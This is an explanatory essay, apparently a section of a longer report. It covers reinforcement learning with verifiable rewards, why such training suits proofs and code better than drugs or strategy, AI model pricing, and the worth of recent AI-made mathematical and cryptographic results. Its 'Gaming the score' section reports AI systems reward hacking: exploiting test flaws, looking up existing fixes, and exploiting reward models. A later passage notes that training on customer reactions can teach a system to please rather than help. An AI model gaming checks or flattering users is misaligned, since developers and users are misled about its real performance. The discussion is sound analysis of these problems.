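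Tests of AI also cover some fields better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the public tests in its index cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor recruits experts for AI developers, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

No one can hire experts to demonstrate work that is better than anyone has ever done. A mathematician can't write out a proof that no mathematician has found, but may be able to check one that a system produces, and the system can then learn from its own scored attempts.

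## How can a system be trained where people cannot supply the answers?

A developer can train a system on problems that nobody has solved, as long as a program can check whether a proposed solution is correct. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and attempts that earn a high score, or reward, become more likely. The reward is verifiable if a program can calculate it without human judgement. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the use of this method in language models to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

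Training repeats the same few steps. The system attempts a problem several times, and its attempts differ because software picks its words partly at random. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then adjusts the system so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failures less likely, and goes on to the next problem. A common version of the method, described in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

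adjustment = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an adjustment of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the system learns nothing.

A system needs to succeed occasionally before training can improve it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that developers look for tasks with a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success 73% of the time. If the system succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, 99% of batches would contain no successes, and it would learn nothing from them. Developers therefore start with a model that has already learned from human text, and add harder tasks as it improves.

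### From Go to proofs and programs

Trial and error can take a system past every human teacher, as it did in the board game Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves, then played against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play also kept the difficulty right, because the opponent was always about as good as the player. Each side won about half the games, however strong the program became.

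In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can score a system's attempts. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a system can produce a thousand wrong proofs and still learn from one valid one. The checker cannot check whether the theorem matters or whether its formal statement matches what mathematicians intended.

In software, developers train systems using tests. A typical task gives the system an old copy of a program with a known fault, and tests that fail until the system fixes the fault. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that the same approach has worked for mathematical reasoning and programming. Tests are less exact than a proof checker, though. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the tests even though some are much better designed than others.

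### Four conditions

Go, proofs and programs suit this kind of training because a system's attempts can be scored reliably and quickly, repeated easily, and allowed to fail safely. Developing a new drug or setting a company's strategy meets these conditions much less well.

| | Reliable score | Quick feedback | Cheap repetition | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, for the statement as written | Usually seconds or minutes | Yes, it needs only compute | Yes |
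| Computer program | Mostly, but tests miss some faults | Seconds to hours | Yes, it needs mainly compute | Yes, on an isolated computer |
| New drug | Only with many patients | Months or years | No, trials can cost millions of dollars | No, it can harm patients |
| Company strategy | No, luck and rivals also affect profits | Often years | No, the company cannot start again from the same position | No, it can cost people their jobs |

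Parts of the harder problems do meet the conditions. An online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of customers and compare sales the next day. A drug company can test in a dish whether a molecule blocks a protein. But solving one part may not solve the whole problem. Drugs enter clinical trials only after looking promising in earlier tests. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, about 90% of them then fail because they don't work well enough or have side effects.

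### The treatment nobody tried

As in Hosu's cancer example, past records can't show what a different treatment would have done. A system trained on them can also misjudge treatments that doctors do use. Suppose a hospital has given each of two treatments to 1,000 patients, with the following results.

| | Mild cases who survived | Severe cases who survived | All who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
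| Treatment B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

Treatment B may do better than treatment A in both mild and severe cases, yet have a lower overall success rate because doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients. A system trained on the overall rates would recommend A. A statistician can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was, but records often leave out the factors that led the doctor to choose one treatment over the other. They also contain no results for a third treatment that no doctor has given.

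The same difficulty arises in modeling single cells. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out that a model can reproduce what happened in an experiment and still fail to predict what an untried intervention would do. The result of that intervention has to come from a simulation or a new experiment.

### Simulated cells

Hosu described a supercomputer that could simulate one gene for a few nanoseconds. Since then, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, have simulated the whole life cycle of a bacterium, including its growth and division. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real cell's. The simulation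 averages the behaviour of molecules instead of tracking every atom.

The simulation of a bacterium is still far from a way to test cancer treatments. The stripped-down bacterium has fewer than 500 genes, compared with about 20,000 in a human cell. Simulating its 105-minute life took six days of computer time, about 80 times as long as growing the real bacterium. But the simulation lets researchers look at everything inside the cell at once, which no single experiment allows.

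A cheaper approach is to train a model on past experiments and have it predict how a cell will respond to a change, such as reducing the activity of one gene. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with deliberately simple methods, and none did better. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a later review, notes that the models beat simple methods on some measures and considers the question open.

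In 2025 the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, ran a contest on this problem that drew final entries from more than 300 teams. Their models did not consistently beat simple methods either, though they improved at some tasks, such as identifying which genes would respond. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder and more useful test. Teams must predict the effect of turning down genes in six types of cell, without seeing how those cells respond to any such change. A model that could do this reliably would supply some of Hosu's missing results, at least for cells in a dish.

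### Automated laboratories

Robots can make real experiments cheaper to repeat. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, and robots in Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory carried them out and returned the results. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of production by 40% compared with the previous record.

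This problem nearly meets all four conditions. The protein glows, so a machine can measure how much of it each mixture made. Results can arrive the same day, each reaction is small, and a failed one harms nobody. But OpenAI tested only one protein, and people still had to handle chemicals and improve the procedures.

Other laboratories can handle more complicated work. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments, according to Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A graduate student may have to log in at night to fix a jammed rack.

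Speed does not make the score reliable. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers announced that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days, but they corrected the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new. Robots also cannot shorten the wait for slow outcomes, such as five-year survival.

### Telling 52% from 50%

Noisy results make slow feedback much more expensive. Suppose the standard drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 52%. A trial with the usual standards has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of patients it needs for each drug is about

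n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two cure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The answer is about 9,800 patients for each drug. If the new drug cured 60%, about 385 for each would be enough. The difference is five times as large, so the trial needs only about one twenty-fifth as many patients.

The table shows how long both halves of the comparison would take if the trials ran one at a time. A one-minute trial might be a test of a computer program.

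| Success rates | Trials of each | At one minute per trial | At one year per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | 9,800 | 14 days | 19,600 years |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 13 hours | 770 years |
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 3 hours | 182 years |

With enough hospitals treating patients at the same time, any of these trials could finish in a year, plus the time needed to find the patients. But the trial of the 52% drug would need 19,600 patients and cost $196 million at $10,000 each. And if each new drug depends on the results of the last trial, ten rounds of improvement still take ten years. If each test took one minute on a computer, a thousand computers could run the same comparison in about 20 minutes.

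Training doesn't need this much certainty before each adjustment. It can make many small adjustments on weak evidence, and much of the noise cancels out. Learning from small differences still takes far more data than learning from large ones. This favours a system that is already good at choosing what to try, because fewer than 200 patients are enough to show the benefit of a treatment that raises the cure rate from 50% to 70%.

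### What a training task costs

Even where a program can score the work, someone has to build the tasks. Developers buy or build "environments", such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for the system to attempt and a grader for each task. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that more than 35 companies sell environments. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000.

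Training on a task often costs more in compute than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $480. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in arguing for expensive ones, but the argument is sound if cheap tasks are useless more often. If half of all $200 tasks are useless, compared with a tenth of $2,000 tasks, then including compute, each useful task costs $5,200 for the cheap kind and about $4,900 for the expensive kind.

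These costs are small for the largest developers. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion. The people they interviewed said the hardest part was keeping up the quality of the tasks while producing many more of them.

### One bit per attempt

A success-or-failure score carries very little information, at most 1 bit however long the attempt was. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with learning from text, where every token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of training. An attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two might use a million tokens, and learning from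 that much text could supply about 3 million bits.

A pass/fail score carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the success rate is 50%. At a 2% success rate, failure is so likely that each score carries an average of only 0.14 bits. Graders can provide more information by giving marks for partial success, but someone then has to decide what counts as progress.

Despite this, reinforcement learning works quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that ten rounds of adjustment are often enough for a clear improvement. It argues that this is because most of the information in text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a pass or fail concerns exactly the result the developer wants. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, although imitation provides information about every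 token.

This explanation is informal, but it fits both the method's success and its dependence on earlier training. A few bits of relevant information can improve a model that can almost do a task, but they couldn't teach it a language. If this explanation is right, a field where people have written little and success is rare would be a poor place to start, even with a perfect checker.

### Does the skill transfer?

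Training on tasks that a program can check would be much more valuable if it also taught systems to do work that no program can check. Early results were discouraging. When DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative expects something similar for language models, with great depth in the areas that developers train and less breadth beyond them.

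Skill does transfer from one checkable task to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on 1,700 expert-built tasks, and its scores on six other tests rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One of those tests consists of 20 programming projects that each last several hours. The model completed 5 of them after training, up from 1, although none of its training tasks was that long.

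Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer to open-ended conversation, which has no single right answer. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 questions each. One copy practised mathematics with a checker, and another practised conversation with a reward model, a separate AI model trained on people's preferences to score answers. The table gives the copies' scores in per cent.

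| | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Trained on mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Trained on conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved conversation, but less than training on conversation did. The gap remained even for a similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, which scored only 65.0. Training on conversation also improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer.

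These results suggest that some of what a system learns is general. They are much weaker evidence about drug discovery or company strategy, because the models were small and another AI system judged the conversations. A reward model also learns what people prefer, so it may underrate an answer that is better than people can appreciate. METR's finding that models design poor tests of AI, despite great progress on checkable tasks, is another reason for doubt.

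### Gaming the score

Training rewards whatever scores well, including cheating. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named cheating as their main concern about quality. A system asked to fix a fault in a program may search the internet for the solution, or find a later version in which someone has already fixed it. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts a system solves the problem 20 times and exploits a flaw in the tests 30 times. The checker passes all 50, so 60% of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats.

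Builders of environments respond by closing each gap they find, which can take many rounds. Models have also become less likely to cheat in this way, according to Barber and Denain. But a more capable system can find gaps that the builders missed. Using a reward model to do the scoring doesn't remove the problem, because, as *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* notes, systems can exploit reward models as well as hand-written rules.

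People also game scores. In Arc Institute's 2025 contest, one of the three scores tended to rise when a team made all its predicted effects larger. Another carried no extra penalty for doing worse than a simple average, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. The 2026 contest uses six measures, which should make gaming harder. A company that judges a strategy by next quarter's profits has the same problem, because cutting research raises those profits.

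### Learning on the job

Developers can also learn from systems that customers already use. This answers part of Hosu's argument, because nobody has to pay for millions of useless failures if the system is good enough to sell. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. If programmers use such a tool a million times a day and quickly keep or reject each change, its developer can collect in about half an hour the 19,600 results needed to tell 52% from 50%.

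The score is the part of this training most likely to go wrong. A programmer may keep a change that looks right and find the fault a year later, and a patient may be pleased with advice that does harm. Training on customers' reactions can therefore teach a system to please them instead of helping them.

Learning in ordinary use can be both fast and reliable if it is well designed, as a medical example shows. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients with Covid-19 to existing treatments. Within about 100 days, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of patients who received it had died, compared with 25.7% of those who received the usual care. This comparison needed about 6,400 patients, and it was quick because each patient's outcome was measured after only four weeks. An AI system could help choose which treatments to compare,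 but doctors would still have to judge each one safe enough to try.

Company strategy is harder, because few companies are alike and none can assign itself two strategies at random. A founder whose company fails learns not only that it failed but also details such as which customers left and which forecasts were wrong. An AI system could learn from such details by predicting each one and comparing it with what happened. It would then learn far more than one bit from a year's work, but only about the strategy the company chose.

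## What do buyers pay for the most capable models?

Developers charge for access to their models, so customers' choices are evidence of what extra capability is worth to them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of competing models, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, using only the OpenRouter data. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, but its customers may not be typical buyers, because most are young technology companies and nearly half of recent usage was programming.

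### A thousandfold fall in price

The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) gives GPT-4's original price as $37.50 per million tokens, for a typical mix of input and output, so a thousandfold fall brings it to about four cents. The price fell roughly 32-fold each year, much faster than the fourfold yearly fall in compute costs that Genewein and colleagues treat as a minimum. Shrinking profit margins may explain part of the difference, since MIRI estimates that GPT-4 originally sold for 1 to 10 times what it cost to run.

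Buyers seem to have spent much of the saving from lower prices on better models, and a lower price doesn't mean that they value the work less. During 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Meanwhile, the typical token came from a more capable model, as the median score on a combined index of tests rose from 0.30 to 0.44. This suggests that many buyers want more capability, but it doesn't show how much extra they would pay for it, because new models often cost the same as the ones they replace. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model's gains closely matched the old one's losses.

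### A 90% discount

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. Many companies can host the same open model and compete on price, whereas a closed model's developer decides who may sell it. Demirer and colleagues put open models' share of usage at under 30%, although their weekly figures rise from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August. The share fell back to 25% by December, partly because programmers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model from xAI. If open tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones on average, a 25% share of tokens is about 3% of spending.

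The discount is between models with the same measured intelligence, so buyers who pay ten times as much for a closed model must be paying for something else. Closed models may have abilities that the tests miss, or buyers may care about privacy, customer support and a familiar brand. Habit probably matters too. On Azure, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to a single model.

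Comparing prices with test scores gives a better measure of the price of capability if we adjust for other differences, such as who made the model, how old it is and whether it is open. Each extra point on the 100-point index then goes with a price about 5% higher, and ten extra points with a price about 68% higher. Buyers who choose the better model presumably think the improvement is worth at least the extra price, and many of the others value it less.

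The study also estimates that the price elasticity of demand is −1.11, which means that a company that cuts its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens and take in about 1% more money. However, this estimate comes only from companies that host the same open model. A customer who moves to a cheaper host gives up no capability and may not use any more AI than before, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate therefore can't show whether a customer would pay twice as much for a model that made half as many mistakes.

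Demirer and colleagues doubt that price cuts raise total spending on AI in the short run, because demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price than demand for any one host. Over longer periods, firms find new uses for AI. The paper cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that businesses' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

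### Three months for $27,000

By late 2026, buyers could choose between models with very different prices. The table compares Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.2, and its middle model, Claude Opus 5.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Prices are per million tokens. The scores come from an index of nine tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. Fable 5.2's score comes from a slightly revised version of the index.

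| | Input price | Output price | Index score | Average cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | 46 | No comparable figure |

Fable 5.2 costs about 21 times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores ten points higher on the index. A point has no fixed economic value, so whether ten points are worth the extra cost depends on the work. The discount on the open model, Kimi, has also shrunk. Kimi costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2, but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model that scores higher than Kimi.

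Kimi looked closer to the frontier on the previous version of the index, where it scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The new version relies more on questions that developers cannot see in advance. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

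Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay with another Artificial Analysis index, designed to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi, the best open model, scored 337 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 368. The earlier Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average delay of four months since January.

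A software firm that uses a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month would pay $12,000 for Fable 5.2 and $3,000 for Kimi, a monthly premium of $9,000. If open models stay three months behind, the firm would pay $27,000 to get a given level of capability three months early. Staying that far ahead permanently would cost $108,000 a year. If an engineer's time costs $125 an hour, Fable 5.2 would have to save the firm 72 more hours a month than Kimi does to justify the premium.

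The premium is smaller if the model processes the same input repeatedly, as coding agents do. Both developers charge only $0.20 per million tokens for input that the model has recently processed. If 90% of the firm's input qualifies for this price, the monthly bills fall to about $4,980 and $1,380, and the premium falls to $3,600.

List prices are also a rough guide because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. On the older index, Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task as Kimi, although its price per token was only twice as high. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi's previous model cost more to run on office tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, despite its lower list price.

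### Where buyers pay for the best

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and to use Fable 5.2, the company's most capable model, for ambitious technical projects. The advice is fairly credible because it steers customers to a cheaper model, with Opus costing half as much per token. But outsiders don't know what either model costs to run, so Anthropic may not earn less from Opus.

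Anthropic's test results help explain the advice. In FrontierCode 2.0, a change to a program counts as a success only if the program's maintainers would accept it. Fable 5.2 succeeds on 49.1% of these tasks and Opus 5.5 on 45.5%. If a coding task costs as much as the average task in the table, using Fable instead of Opus for 100 of them costs $1,650 more and yields 3.6 more successes, or about $460 for each extra success. That is worth paying only if an engineer would need nearly four hours to do the task instead. On a test of office work, Opus has a slightly higher overall rating than Fable.

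The gap is much wider on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41.3% and Opus 5.5 on 21.3%. At an average fee of $583, that 20-point difference is worth about $117 per project to a client who would otherwise pay a professional. Fable is the better choice for that client if it costs less than $117 more per attempt. Running Fable with less computation to save money may not work, because LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) finds the model worthwhile only at its high effort setting.

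OpenRouter's customers also paid for more capable models for some uses but not others. In the month to early December 2025, the average score of the models they used was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Once a model translates a product description correctly, a more capable one adds nothing. The best available model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of all tokens came from models that scored no more than 0.6. The best model might have taken the whole market if all models had cost the same.

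Buyers sometimes pay more for work where mistakes seem less serious. Input for search engine optimisation, which helps web pages appear higher in search results, cost an average of $1.40 per million tokens. Input for legal work averaged $0.16, perhaps because much of the work was routine, such as sorting documents. Not all programmers wanted the best model. In 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead in programming from Anthropic's models by being fast and cheap.

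Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from the same newsletter, predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation. This account fits the evidence that the price of any given capability falls steeply while some buyers keep paying for the newest one. If it is right, a developer must keep improving its models to continue charging a premium.

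Prices have fallen even for the newest models. In June 2026, Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens, less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released to selected organisations in April. By November, the more capable Fable 5.2 cost $8. Competition may have forced these cuts, or the models may have become cheaper to run.

### A $1.75 trillion company

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion. Customers pay voluntarily, so as a group they presumably expect at least that much benefit, though some may be mistaken. But the figure includes payments for cheaper models as well as the best ones, and it doesn't show how much customers would have paid for an ordinary substitute.

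Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the closing price that day valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company's market value is what investors will pay for its expected future profits. If profits grow at a steady rate, a simple estimate is

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

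A value of $1.75 trillion implies a profit of $87.5 billion next year if investors require a 10% return and profit grows 5% a year. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the August rate, so investors must expect much faster growth for some years.

Investors could value the company at $1.75 trillion without thinking that outcome is likely. A 20% chance that it is worth $8.75 trillion and an 80% chance that it is worth nothing also give an expected value of $1.75 trillion. The valuation also doesn't show whether investors expect the profits to come from superhuman ability or from vast amounts of ordinary office work.

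Valuations can also change much faster than a technology's usefulness. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. This implies the company's value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in around two weeks, and its models can't have become that much more useful in that time.

Profit and benefit to society can even move in opposite directions. Suppose customers pay a developer $65 billion a year for work that is worth $200 billion to them, and the models cost $30 billion to run. The developer makes $35 billion and its customers gain $135 billion. If a good open model then forces the developer to cut prices until revenue falls to $35 billion, while usage stays the same, its profit drops to $5 billion and the customers' gain rises to $165 billion. The total benefit is still $170 billion, but shares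 valued in proportion to profit would lose about 86% of their value. SemiAnalysis describes a worry that open models will turn AI into a commodity in this way.

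## What have superhuman results been worth so far?

A single result that people had tried and failed to reach is easier to value than a company, whose value depends on hopes about everything it might sell. For a single result, one can ask what it cost, who benefits and whether anyone can charge for it.

### A million-dollar proof

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, proved it with Claude and announced the proof on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step is valid. Alpöge's timeline, described in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers just under six weeks, from 6 October to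 16 November.

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the work took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The nearest comparison is the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens. That many tokens would cost $1.3 million at GPT-6.1 Sol's price and $5.2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's. These figures are only rough guides because OpenAI used a more capable internal model, but they are consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computing.

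The prize for each problem is $1 million, so OpenAI would probably have lost money even with the prize, which it does not intend to claim. Nobody has yet received the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof before it awards the prize.

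The practical benefits are small so far, partly because mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a test that identifies prime numbers with certainty if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. For a 309-digit prime, of the kind used in encryption, the test takes about a million rounds. Ordinary software runs perhaps 40 rounds with randomly chosen numbers, and wrongly accepts a given non-prime less than once in 10^24 tries. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised hypothesis, so Miller's test is now proven to be always correct, but nobody is likely to do 25,000 times as much computing to remove such a small risk.

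The methods in the proof may be worth more than the theorem. Williams quotes Terence Tao's view that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. The proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. Understanding it will also take a lot of skilled work. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) describes working very hard for two weeks on another AI-generated proof, in a field where he is a leading expert, and understanding only a small part of it.

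### Fewer steps, no savings

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners, phones and audio software all use it. Since 1965, engineers have computed it with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps for n samples. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about

n × (log n)^(1 − ε)

steps, where ε is 10^−13, or a tenth of a trillionth. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and the standard method takes about 20 million steps. The new formula reduces this by less than a hundred-thousandth of one step. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now". He also wondered whether the saving might grow.

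The theoretical saving grew within seven weeks. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that about n × √(log n) operations are enough, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and that no method can do fundamentally better in the standard theoretical model. At a million samples, √(log n) is about 4.5, so the greatest possible saving is a factor of four to five. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, expects very little to change in practice. The theoretical model counts only arithmetic, while real programs spend much of their time moving data. OpenAI also published neither a working program nor the constant that multiplies n × √(log n).

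If the new method's constant is C times the old one's, the new method matches the old one when √(log n) equals C.

| Size of the new constant compared with the old | Samples needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 |
| 5 times | 34 million |
| 10 times | About 10^30 |
| 100 times | A number with 3,011 digits |

Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. According to *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), most but not all of AI's recent algorithms seem to be galactic.

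Such results can still matter to science. Harvey co-wrote the previous record for multiplying large integers, which experts widely believed nobody could beat. The new algorithm improves the exponent by only 2^−182, but Harvey calls this an enormous advance because it is far larger than the improvements earlier researchers had struggled to make. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, is more critical and argues that complexity theory as a whole has lost sight of the practical problems it began with. They could both be right, since a surprising theorem can change what researchers think is possible without making any practical computation faster.

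The spanning-tree result is similar. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns that need a power line. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) proved that a computer can find one in time proportional to the number of possible links, without using random choices. The paper credited the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Computer scientists had wanted such a proof for decades, but a method that uses random choices had achieved the same speed, on average, since the 1990s. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method without random choices that was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. The new proof implies that their method also runs in time proportional to the number of possible links.

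A textbook method first sorts the links by price, which takes about 20 comparisons per link for a million links. The first explicit limit for the new approach was 944 comparisons per link, nearly 50 times as many. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, soon cut this to under 5.824 and proved that some networks require more than 1.641. Zadeh counts only comparisons and ignores all the computing between them, so a program that meets the 5.824 limit isn't necessarily faster. But the improvement shows how quickly others can build on a published result without paying whoever found it.

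Smaller improvements to working software can be worth much more. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. For a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing, 0.7% is worth $350 million a year. Google could profit from the rule without selling it because it owned the data centres.

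### $100,000 to break HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which verify who sent a message or software update. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in AI use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

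Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the benefit is the avoided cost of deploying it and later having to replace it. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal computer systems to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. Replacing one weak signature scheme should cost much less, but private companies would also have to pay. The table shows three possible estimates of the saving, based on guessed probabilities.

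| | Chance that HAWK would have come into wide use before anyone found the flaw | Cost of replacing it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Middle | 5% | $700 million | $35 million |
| High | 20% | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |

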